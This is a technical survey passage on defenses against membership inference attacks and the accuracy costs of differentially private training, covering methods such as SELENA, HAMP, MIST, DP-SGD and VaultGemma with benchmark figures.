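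The maximum in the formula covers only the kind of attack classifier that the developer trains, so other attacks may still succeed, as Song and Mittal showed with simple thresholds. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *MIST*, found that adversarial regularization can also lower the average risk without helping the members most at risk. They trained AlexNet, a small, old type of image network, on CIFAR-100 and ran several attacks, including LiRA. At an FPR of 1%, the strongest attack found 26% of all members without a defense and 8% after adversarial regularization. Among the 1,000 members that were most exposed in undefended models, the strongest attack found 74% without the defense and 83% with it.

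The defense also lowers accuracy on new records. Chen and Pattabiraman measured an average drop of 7.5 percentage points across five data sets and a drop of 15 points on CIFAR-100.

### Training a second model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model trained earlier. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's distillation for membership privacy (DMP), the developer trains the teacher on the private records without any protection, uses it to label a separate reference set, and releases only a student trained on that set.

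In distillation for membership privacy (DMP), the student model never trains on a private record. This resembles PATE, but DMP has only one teacher and adds no noise to the teacher's predictions, so it offers no formal privacy guarantee. The teacher's predictions on reference records can still depend on what it memorized about similar private records.

DMP also needs suitable reference data. A hospital may have no such public records, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that it could train a generator on its private records and use the synthetic records it produces. When Chen and Pattabiraman tested this version on four data sets, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on average, and by about 12 on both CIFAR-100 and the Texas hospital stays. When Li and colleagues tried it with AlexNet, the student's training did not converge.

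SELENA, which Tang and colleagues published in 2022, avoids the need for other data:

1. The developer divides the training records into 25 overlapping subsets and trains a sub-model on each.
2. For each training record, the developer averages the predictions of ten sub-models that did not train on it.
3. The developer trains a new model on all the records, with these averages in place of the labels, and releases only this model.

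In the earlier example, a classifier that never trained on the photograph of a truck half buried in snow gives "truck" a probability of 0.10. Under SELENA, the final model learns from sub-models that did not train on the photograph, so its target for "truck" is about 0.10. It should then treat the photograph much as it would a new one.

Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who queries the set of sub-models with only one record learns nothing about whether that record was in the training data. The proof does not cover how the record affects the sub-models' answers for other records, and the final model also learns from those answers.

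The accuracy loss from SELENA is uncertain. Chen and Pattabiraman measured an average loss of 2.3 percentage points over five data sets, and 1.2 points on the hospital-stay data. Li and colleagues used a larger training set from the same hospital data and reported a drop of more than 25%. SELENA also takes a lot of computing. In Li and colleagues' timing test, it took 5.6 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for ordinary training.

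### Reshaping the loss

Ordinary training pushes the loss on every member toward zero. RelaxLoss (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) instead keeps the loss near a threshold that the developer chooses. Each training step proceeds as usual if the current batch's average loss is above the threshold, but is modified to raise the loss if the average is below it. The members' losses stay higher and vary more, so they overlap with those of non-members.

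Variation matters because of a result by Yeom and colleagues. For models that predict a number instead of a label, they approximated the attacker's advantage as

erf(1/√2) − erf(σ_S / (√2 × σ_D)),

where σ_S and σ_D measure how widely the model's errors vary on members and on non-members. The erf(1/√2) term is the share of a bell curve within one standard deviation of its center, or 68%. If members' errors vary half as widely as those of non-members, the advantage is 68% − 38% = 30%. If they vary equally, it is zero.

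Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, object that raising the loss at some steps and lowering it at others can make training unstable and leave the model less accurate. They get more variation by changing the shape of the loss. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, is convex, which here means that it becomes steeper as p falls. Its slope is −10 at p = 0.1 and −1.1 at p = 0.9. Training therefore works hardest on the records that lag behind, and the members end up close together. Liu and colleagues proved that convex losses favor low variation and that concave ones favor high variation. They combine the two:

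loss = α × (−log p) + (1 − α) × (−p − p²/2).

The second term has a slope of −1.1 at p = 0.1 and −1.9 at p = 0.9. With α = 0.5, the combined slopes are −5.6 and −1.5, so the slope for a poorly fitted record is less than four times that for a well-fitted one, instead of nine times. Both terms still decrease as p rises, so no training step has to raise the loss.

In the headline result of Liu and colleagues, the advantage of an attack that uses the loss fell from 29.67% to 18.40%, and the model's accuracy did not drop. They describe this as a reduction of 62%, but the reduction is 38%, and 62% is the share of the advantage that remains. An attack with an advantage of 18.40% is still right 59% of the time when half of the candidates are members. They list attack classifiers, thresholds on measures such as the loss, and attacks with rotated or shifted images. None of these compares a record with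 models that did not train on it. The new loss might protect outliers, since it pushes hard records less, but these attacks are a poor test of that.

Chen and Pattabiraman's HAMP combines output masking with changes to the labels and loss during training. It gives the correct label a probability p and divides the rest equally among the other labels. The developer chooses p so that the entropy of the resulting label distribution is at least a fraction γ of its maximum. With ten labels and γ = 0.9, the correct label gets about 35% and each of the others about 7%. An added loss term favors uncertain predictions.

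On the shopping records, the average entropy of an ordinary model's scores was 0.39 for members and 0.58 for non-members. HAMP's training raised these averages to 4.485 and 4.490, close to the maximum of 4.6 for 100 labels. The training also makes the predicted labels less revealing. On CIFAR-100, an attacker had to change members by 0.342 on average, and non-members by 0.226, to flip an ordinary model's label. With HAMP, these distances were 0.289 and 0.234, so the difference shrank by about half. Label smoothing also uses soft labels, but they are much less soft because its purpose is accuracy.

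### Protecting only the exposed records

All of these methods treat every training record alike. Li and colleagues argue that this wastes accuracy, because most records have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Their own defense, MIST (Membership-Invariant Subspace Training), aims to hold back only on records that the model would not fit otherwise. Each round of training has these steps:

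1. The developer divides the records into a few groups, usually two to four, and makes a copy of the current model for each group.
2. Each copy trains on its own group.
3. For each record in its group, each copy then moves its probability for the correct label toward the average that the other copies give.
4. The developer averages the parameters of all the copies to get the model for the next round.

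If a copy gives an ordinary truck a probability of 0.97 and the others give it 0.96, step 3 changes almost nothing. If a copy gives the snowy truck 0.60 after training on it and the others give it 0.10, step 3 pulls the copy back strongly. The other copies only approximate models that never trained on the photograph, because they all start from the averaged model, which may have learned something about the photograph in earlier rounds.

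Li and colleagues combined MIST with mixup on the images and assumed that attackers knew the defense and could train shadow models with it. At an FPR of 0.1%, the strongest attack's TPR fell from 12.8% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10, averaged over three types of network, and from 36.9% to 3.0% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on new images dropped by less than one percentage point, and training took about twice as long as usual.

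They also measured the TPR at an FPR of 1% on the 1,000 most exposed records, using AlexNet:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 31.7% |
| Adversarial regularization | 83.3% | 27.7% |
| HAMP, training part only | 41.5% | 16.2% |
| DP-SGD with very little noise | 18.8% | 29.0% |
| MIST with mixup | 16.1% | 13.2% |

MIST did best on both data sets, although DP-SGD came close on CIFAR-100. The networks were only about 30% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 70% on CIFAR-10, so the ranking may not hold for models that a company would release.

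A simpler way to protect exposed records is to leave them out. The developer attacks a first model, removes the records that the attack finds most easily, and trains again. Khalil and colleagues recommend this as one option, and it does protect the removed records. But in tests by Li and colleagues, the remaining records became easier to find. Against the ordinary CIFAR-100 model, an attack with an FPR of 1% found 25.65% of the 20,000 members. Li and colleagues estimated that removing the 1,000 most exposed records should lower the TPR to about 21%. This is somewhat too low, because it assumes the attack had found all 1,000. The attack had found only about 74% of them, and removal also shrinks the pool, so the TPR should have fallen to about 23%. Instead, it rose to 26.53% after retraining. On CIFAR-10, it also rose slightly, from 18.78% to 19.11%.

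Carlini, Jagielski and others described this in 2022 as the privacy onion effect. Once the outermost layer of outliers is removed, records that used to have similar neighbors in the data become outliers. A record's exposure depends on which other records the model trains on, so a list of exposed patients can change when the training data changes. Khalil and colleagues list new risks after removal as a question for future work.

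Removal also makes the model less accurate for the people it protects. The retrained CIFAR-100 model correctly labeled only 8% of the 1,000 removed images. In a clinic, the removed records would belong to patients with unusual conditions, and the model would do badly on similar future patients.

### A test on the most exposed records

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr re-tested five heuristic defenses in 2024. They criticized earlier evaluations for averaging over all records, often using attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defense, and comparing the defense with a poor version of DP-SGD.

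A hypothetical defense that publishes only whether one particular person is in the training data shows the problem with averages. If that person is one of 10,000 members, an attack identifies them with certainty and learns nothing about the others, so its TPR is 0.01% at an FPR of zero. The defense looks excellent even by the strict measure, TPR at low FPR, and looks better as the developer adds training records, although that person has no privacy.

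Real data have a milder form of the same problem. As noted earlier, the average TPR was 4%, but the most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure each image's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The combined TPR for the 500 most exposed images was only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. The most exposed images had wrong labels (people labeled "truck"), were ambiguous (a bird on a car), or were unusual (a boat on land).

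Training 20,000 models for every defense is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues inserted canaries, which are records chosen to behave like the most exposed ones. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels work well as canaries. With 500 of them and 64 models, the measured true positive rate came close to that of the most exposed real image.

#### Adapting the test to each defense

All the experiments used CIFAR-10. Every model trained on the same 49,500 images plus a random half of 500 test records. Each of the 64 models served in turn as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false accusations. Aerni and colleagues adjusted the defenses that have a privacy setting to leak as little as possible while staying at least 88% accurate on new images. They left out MemGuard and adversarial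 regularization because earlier work had already broken them.

Attacking HAMP required a different method because HAMP hides the model's confidence scores. Aerni and colleagues submitted 18 mirrored and shifted copies of each image and recorded which ones the model labeled correctly. A simple classifier, trained on the shadow models' answers, then computed a membership score from this pattern.

Testing SELENA required different canaries. A mislabeled image alone has little effect on the final model, because the sub-models that answer for it did not train on it. But if a near-duplicate is also in the training data, some of the sub-models that answer for the duplicate did train on the mislabeled image, and they pass the wrong label on to the final model. Mislabeled images alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. The TPR was 52.7% when each had a duplicate that was in the training data half of the time, and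 99.7% when the duplicate was always there.

Tang and colleagues thought pairs of similar examples with different labels were unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including two very similar birds, one of them labeled "airplane". They consider the setting with permanent mislabeled duplicates not entirely realistic, so they use the 52.7% figure. Hospital data may well contain such pairs, since patients often have several similar records and staff make coding errors.

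The other two methods are not among the defenses described above:

- Data-free distillation works like DMP, but the student trains only on synthetic images that a generator produces with the teacher's help. Earlier authors had argued that it was private by comparing the synthetic images with the real ones by eye.
- Self-supervised learning first trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, without using any labels. The encoder learns to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same image. The developer then trains a simple classifier on top of it. Aerni and colleagues included two versions, SimCLR and MoCo, as an example of training that standard attacks fit badly.

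For the self-supervised models, the attack measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for altered copies of a candidate. The encoder trains without labels, so mislabeling images would have no effect. The canaries were therefore ImageNet images, which look unlike anything in CIFAR-10. This attack had white-box access to the encoder, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

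#### What the test found

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first for LiRA on ordinary images and then for the adapted attack on canaries. The accuracy figures come from the models trained with canaries.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | TPR, ordinary images | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
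| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The undefended model was trained on mirrored and shifted copies of its images, with a small L2 penalty. An attacker could still identify every canary, so these ordinary measures against overfitting did not protect the most exposed records here.

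The ranking changes completely between the last two columns. Data-free distillation leaks the least of all the heuristic defenses on ordinary images but the second most on canaries. Although the student trained only on synthetic images labeled by the teacher, an attacker could tell in 72% of cases that the teacher had trained on a particular mislabeled image. Aerni and colleagues leave the question of exactly how this information leaks to later work, but the result shows that we can't judge privacy by how the synthetic images look.

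RelaxLoss did worst, even though Aerni and colleagues attacked it with plain LiRA, probably because RelaxLoss controls only the average loss of a batch. The model can fit a few mislabeled images closely while the average stays above the threshold.

HAMP did best of the heuristic defenses, but its measured leakage is probably too low. When Aerni and colleagues gave LiRA the scores that HAMP normally hides, the attack found more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack did. They expect that stronger label-only attacks could close much of this gap. To do this well, the tuned version of HAMP also needed an extreme setting of γ = 0.9997, which gives the correct label a probability of about 11% and each of the nine others about 10%.

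At comparable accuracy, DP-SGD clearly leaked the least. At about 88%, it leaked a tenth as much as HAMP on canaries. Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements to the method and added very little noise, so ε was above 3,000 for the medium version and above 10⁸ for the high-accuracy one. Values this large give no meaningful privacy guarantee, so DP-SGD is a heuristic defense here, supported only by experiments, as HAMP is. None of the original papers on the five methods compared its defense with a DP-SGD model more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, so their DP-SGD baselines were much less accurate than the defenses they proposed.

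Clipping probably explains much of this result, because a mislabeled record produces a large gradient and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. The defense thus acts most strongly on the records that leak most, and the developer does not need to identify them.

The verdict calls for caution, partly because it comes from one data set of small photographs. Aerni and colleagues tested DP-SGD with LiRA and the worst of three kinds of canary. They knew of no attack on the final model that was better adapted to DP-SGD, so the true leakage may be higher. They do not claim that DP-SGD is the best defense everywhere. It also lost its lead at the highest accuracies. When they raised its accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%, the TPR on canaries rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than that and leaked less on its own canaries, though not in the harsher setting with permanent duplicates.

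Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defense can do well in this range without public data. They cite Feldman's (2020) proof that a classifier has to memorize some labels to be as accurate as possible on data with many rare cases. To label a rare kind of image correctly, the model may have to memorize the only similar example in its training data, which makes that example easy to detect.

#### Defenses outside the re-test

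Aerni and colleagues did not test MIST or Convex-Concave Loss. The evaluation of MIST came closer to their standard than most, since it included LiRA, attackers who knew the defense, and a separate measurement on exposed records. But Li and colleagues picked those records by attacking undefended models, which can miss records that are vulnerable under the defense. For example, SELENA's weak point is a mislabeled image with a near-duplicate, which an attack on an ordinary model would not single out. A test of MIST would need canaries designed for it, such as groups of similar outliers that land in different copies and support one another when MIST compares the copies' outputs.

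Khalil and colleagues published their comparison in November 2025, more than a year after the re-test, but it still relies on averages and single-threshold attacks. Its DP-SGD model was 59.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 88.3% for the less accurate of the two main baselines in the re-test. These accuracies are not directly comparable, because the DP-SGD model has a moderate privacy guarantee (ε = 4.95) and the baseline has none. A developer willing to use an L2 penalty without a proof should compare it with DP-SGD at the same accuracy, also without a proof, and measure both on the records that are hardest to protect.

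## What differentially private training costs in accuracy

The DP-SGD models that did best in Aerni and colleagues' re-test were 88% to 91% accurate on CIFAR-10, but their ε was above 3,000, which gives no useful privacy guarantee. Models with an ε of 8 or less are usually less accurate. The loss in accuracy depends mainly on how many records the developer has and whether the developer can start from a model trained on other data.

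The measured accuracy loss also depends on the non-private model chosen as the baseline. The loss is often much larger against the best non-private model for the task than against the same network trained without privacy, because the networks that work well in private training are not always the most accurate ones without it.

### CIFAR-10 from 2016 to 2022

Most studies of the accuracy cost use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in 10 categories. All CIFAR-10 figures below are for training with a δ of 0.00001.

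In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8. They took the network's early layers from a model trained on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, and trained only the later layers with DP-SGD. Without privacy, the same setup was about 80% accurate, and training every layer on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy to about 86%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, showed that deep networks trained privately from raw pixels did worse than a much older technique. They trained a small network on the output of a ScatterNet, a fixed set of filters that respond to edges at various scales and angles. The filters are not learned from the data, so they use none of the privacy budget. This network reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3, whereas the best earlier network trained from pixels reached 66.2% at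 ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh explain that training on good features converges in fewer steps, and the privacy budget limits the number of steps. But the filters also limit accuracy, as a linear classifier that used them reached only 71.1% even when trained without privacy.

Two years later, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with a 40-layer network that exceeds 95% when trained without privacy. Many researchers had expected large networks to do badly, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter and the norm of the noise grows with the number of parameters.

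| Method | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | not given | 67% | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, fixed filters | none | 60.3% | 67.2% | not given | not given | about 71% |
| De and colleagues | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% | over 95% |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% | not given |

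At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the fixed filters are still more accurate than the deep network. At ε = 8, the deep network makes about four times as many mistakes as it would if trained without privacy.

### What closed part of the gap

De and colleagues added the changes one at a time to the same network at ε = 8 and measured the effect of each on 5,000 images held out of training.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
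| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalization | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over training | 79.7% |

Because batch normalization breaks the privacy proof, the first change is to replace it. Group normalization rescales the network's internal values using only the image being processed. Weight standardization similarly rescales the network's parameters.

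Larger batches help because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so the noise is spread over more records. Each record then takes part in more steps, so the developer has to raise the noise multiplier σ, but σ grows more slowly than the batch. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) gives an example at ε = 4 in which increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 required raising σ from 0.88 to 2.49. Because σ less than tripled while the batch grew 16-fold, the noise in the average gradient fell by a factor of more than five.

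The same paper also measured the ratio of the true gradient's length to the noise's length. On CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 0.06 to 1.75 over the same range of batch sizes. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images but ten times as many categories, it rose only from 0.05 to 0.20. Large batches therefore help much less when there are few examples of each category.

Altered copies, such as mirrored and shifted images, needed a different treatment from the usual one. Ordinary training uses one random copy per step, which lowered accuracy under DP-SGD. De and colleagues instead computed the gradient for K copies of an image and averaged them before clipping:

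clipped contribution = clip((1/K) × Σ_j gradient of copy j).

Averaging the copies' gradients before clipping keeps one photograph's contribution to the sum at C or less. If each copy were clipped separately, 16 copies could contribute up to 16C, and the noise would have to be 16 times as large. Averaging the parameters over training doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee either, because the proof already assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies per image, the network reached the 81.4% accuracy in the earlier table.

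These accuracies are slightly too high for the stated ε, because both De and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh tried many settings on the private data and did not count the privacy lost in doing so.

### Results since 2022

Later work has improved accuracy most at small ε. In 2023, Tang, Panda and others pretrained a network on images generated by random processes, without using any photographs, and reached 72.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. *FIBER* (2026), which filters noise out of successive gradients, reports 70.7% for a small network at the same ε.

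At larger ε, De and colleagues' figures are still a common reference. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) uses them as the best results for DP-SGD from scratch. Its own method reaches 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 but protects each record's input and not its label, so its figure does not describe the same protection as theirs. In a clinic's data, the unprotected label may be the diagnosis.

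Many papers report gains over a weak version of DP-SGD. Shanmugam and colleagues process DP-SGD's noisy gradients without weakening the privacy guarantee, and raise accuracy by up to 20.9 percentage points. But their best CIFAR-10 model reaches only 50.3% accuracy at ε = 4, compared with 73.5% for De and colleagues' model. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports a slight gain over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 for ε above 1.

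Such gains do not always carry over to other tasks. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) re-ran 11 techniques from the literature. All 11 reproduced the published results in their original settings, but only seven achieved the full claimed improvement on other data sets or networks. Some of the original papers had reported only one training run.

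### Pretraining on public data

The largest accuracy gains come from training a network without privacy on public data, then continuing with DP-SGD on the private records. The network then has much less to learn from the private records. Tramèr and Boneh reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with features learned from ImageNet photographs. They estimated that without public data, a deep network would need about ten times as many private records to beat their fixed filters.

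De and colleagues used the same approach on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with a network pretrained on JFT-4B, a collection of four billion labeled images. The network reached 84.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy. The guarantee at ε = 1 therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Training from scratch at ε = 8 had lowered it by more than 40 points, to 32.4% from the roughly 76% that a standard network of the same size reaches without privacy. However, JFT-4B is an internal Google data set, so outsiders cannot check what is in it.

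Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected to pretraining on public web data before private fine-tuning in a position paper. Their main point is that a photograph or letter may be accessible on the web even though the person it concerns did not post it or agree to its use. A model pretrained on such material can memorize it. If its developer then calls the fine-tuned model "differentially private", users may believe the guarantee covers everyone in the training data, when it covers only those in the fine-tuning data. They also noted that pretraining helps the largest models most. Users often cannot run these on their own devices, so they have to send their private data to a company.

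Private fine-tuning still protects the records it covers, such as those of a clinic's patients, whatever happened in pretraining. The clinic also doesn't expose the pretraining web data any further by using an existing model. This is a good argument for the clinic, but it doesn't address the privacy concerns of the people in the pretraining data. Developers can respond to those concerns by choosing public data whose subjects agreed to its use, by using artificial images as Tang, Panda and others did, or by pretraining privately as well.

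The position paper also questioned whether the benchmarks measure anything relevant to sensitive data. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of everyday things, so pretraining on one helps with the other. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two collections of medical images, CheXpert, with 224,316 chest X-rays, and EyePACS, with 35,126 training images of retinas. The scores are AUCs for the diagnosis, where guessing gives 50%.

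| Data and training method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same method, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fixed filters and small network | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Chest X-rays, deep network from scratch | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Chest X-rays, deep network pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Retinas, fixed filters and small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Retinas, deep network from scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
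| Retinas, deep network pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

The pretrained network that reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 did only slightly better on the X-rays than fixed filters, which use no public data. Pretraining helped a lot on the retinal images. Some changes that had helped on CIFAR-10 did not help here. Training on altered copies of the images generally improved results on the X-rays but not on the retinal images.

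With the fixed filters, privacy seems to lower the X-ray score only slightly, since removing it adds just 2.5 points to the score at ε = 1. But Mokhtari and colleagues list 93.7% for the best non-private system, so a clinic that chose the filters for privacy would lose about 15 points. The best private result they list, by Berrada and others, used a larger public collection and reached 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8. This suggests that pretraining can work even when the private images look unlike the public ones, though the result is still several points below the best non-private system.

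The privacy guarantee in these tests applies to each image separately. CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient, so protecting each patient as strongly would reduce accuracy more than the table shows.

### Language models

Private fine-tuning also works well for text. Yu, Naik and others reported in 2021 that RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, reached 87.8% accuracy at ε = 6.7 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the total noise. Shanmugam and colleagues found that the choice of private training method makes little difference when fine-tuning is restricted in this way.

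*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model with one billion parameters, argues that private fine-tuning alone is not enough. Language models are trained on most of their data in pretraining and may memorize personal details then, which private fine-tuning does not erase. Google therefore trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD from the beginning, on the 13 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained entirely with a DP guarantee.

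#### Choosing the settings

At this size, a developer can afford only one full training run. Developers of ordinary language models predict the loss from the model's size and the amount of training, using formulas called scaling laws that are fitted to many small runs. Scaling laws for private training need a third input, the noise-to-batch ratio, which is σ divided by the batch size.

Google's team built on scaling laws for private training that McKenna and others published in 2025. For each combination of model size and noise-to-batch ratio, the team made seven runs with different step sizes and fitted a parabola to the final losses, whose lowest point gave the best step size. It then made five runs of different lengths and fitted

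loss = E + A / T^α,

where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are fitted constants. A further model, fitted to predictions from these curves, estimated the loss for any combination of size, steps and noise. Several combinations promised similar results. The prediction for the final run was within 1% of the actual loss.

The chosen run took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, or roughly four passes through the data, and used σ = 0.61. The noise in each entry of the average gradient was about a millionth of the clipping norm C, but across a billion parameters the noise vector had a length of about 0.04C. With smaller batches, the noise would have obscured much more of the gradient.

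#### The guarantee and the results

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each repeated sequence separately, so ε for seven copies together could be as high as 14.

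The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Gemma 3 is a newer Google model of the same size, and GPT-2 is a slightly larger model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, ε ≤ 2 | Gemma 3, no privacy | GPT-2, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
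| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as good as non-private models from five years earlier. This is a little generous, since GPT-2 scored higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag after training on a tiny fraction of the text. The comparison with Gemma 3 may overstate how much accuracy private training loses, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. The loss is largest on TriviaQA, perhaps partly because a fact that occurs in very few sequences is hard to learn under this guarantee.

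Google also tested memorization by giving each model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly, while VaultGemma reproduced none that Google could detect. This attack is much weaker than membership inference, so the result adds little to the proof, but it tests for the kind of leak that users of a language model are most likely to notice.

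### Compute and memory

Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately. A single gradient for a billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes at the usual precision, so developers save memory by processing a batch in small portions and adding up the clipped results. VaultGemma's training used 2,048 of Google's AI chips, processed four sequences at a time on each, and combined 64 such rounds for every step. The team also shortened the sequences to reduce computation, which allowed larger batches.

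In Khalil and colleagues' comparison, DP-SGD took 2.9 times as long as ordinary training on the shopping records and 2.2 times as long on CIFAR-10. The methods that recover accuracy need more computation. Computing gradients for 32 altered copies of each image takes about 32 times as much computation per step as for one copy.

More computation can also reduce ε without reducing accuracy. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* reports that increasing both the batch size and the number of passes through ImageNet by a factor of 64 cut ε from 980 million to 67,000, while accuracy stayed near 57%. Neither ε gives a meaningful guarantee. Still, a developer with little computing power loses some accuracy that one with more could keep at the same ε.

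### Why some loss may be unavoidable

Better methods and more computing may not remove the whole gap, because DP limits what a model can learn from any one record. Let S in the definition of DP be the set of models that label a certain record correctly. Then

Pr[correct if trained on the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[correct if not] + δ.

Suppose a clinic has one patient with a very rare condition, and a model trained without that patient's record names the condition 2% of the time. Training on the record can raise this to at most 5.4% at ε = 1 and about 40% at ε = 3. At ε = 8, the inequality sets no limit. With five similar patients, the exponent is five times as large, so a model could in principle learn the condition from them even at ε = 1.

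This limit matters only if single records are useful for predicting new cases. Feldman argued in 2020 that they often are, because real data tend to have a long tail, with many kinds of record that are each very rare. If a kind appears only once in the training data, the developer can't tell whether it makes up one in ten thousand future cases or one in ten million. A model that ignores all such records loses accuracy on the kinds that do come back. Feldman proved that the extra error is at least

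τ × (number of single examples that the model fails to fit),

where τ is the average share of future cases that belong to a kind seen once. In an invented data set of 10,000 patients, suppose that 500 are the only example of their kind and that τ is 0.00005. A model that learned from none of them would lose at least 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang then tested the idea on image collections, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained thousands of models on random subsets and compared how often models labeled each image correctly with and without it in their training data. The difference measures how strongly models memorize the image's label. Leaving the most memorized images out of training lowered accuracy on new images more than leaving out the same number of random ones. Feldman and Zhang also found new images that models labeled correctly mainly because of one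 memorized training image, and the two usually looked very similar.

The argument does not determine how much accuracy a particular task loses. A larger data set may include several examples of a kind that would appear only once in a smaller one, and a model pretrained on public data may already have learned the rare kinds. Both are less likely for a clinic that treats an uncommon disease.

#### Who bears the loss

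The same limit affects small groups of people more than large ones. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a classifier to identify gender from photographs of faces, few of them dark-skinned. DP-SGD lowered accuracy for these faces more than for light-skinned ones, widening a gap that existed without it.

Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping limits the influence of records that the model fits badly, as it did with the mislabeled canaries, and these records often belong to people unlike most others in the data. The noise is the same size however few people share a pattern. In the earlier example, the combined contribution of 600 patients was much larger than the noise, but ten such patients would contribute only 5, which noise with a standard deviation of 4 can easily hide.

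A clinic might accept an average accuracy loss of two percentage points without noticing that most of it falls on one small group. Berrada and others found in 2023 that their private medical classifiers, pretrained on public images, had no larger differences between demographic groups than non-private ones. Good pretraining may therefore remove much of the extra harm that private training does to small groups, but a clinic would have to check its own groups, which is difficult when they are small.

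### The dispute over large values of ε

Most of the accurate models above have an ε of 8, and researchers disagree about how much protection that provides. De and colleagues themselves repeat the rule of thumb that ε should be "a small constant". Critics say that a guarantee at ε = 8 rules out very little, and that a developer who reports one is relying on DP's reputation without providing the protection it implies. Others point out that models with this ε resist known attacks well, and that the proof assumes an attacker far stronger than any real one.

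The critics are too harsh if they rely only on ε. For a run whose trade-off curve is close to Gaussian, as is usual for DP-SGD, an ε of 8 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 1.7, which lies between the values that Dong and colleagues call borderline and basically not private. At that μ, no attack could find more than about 8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA found about the same share, 8.4%, in an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but that was an average over all members. The limit for the private model also holds for the most exposed record, which an attacker can identify almost every time in an ordinary model.

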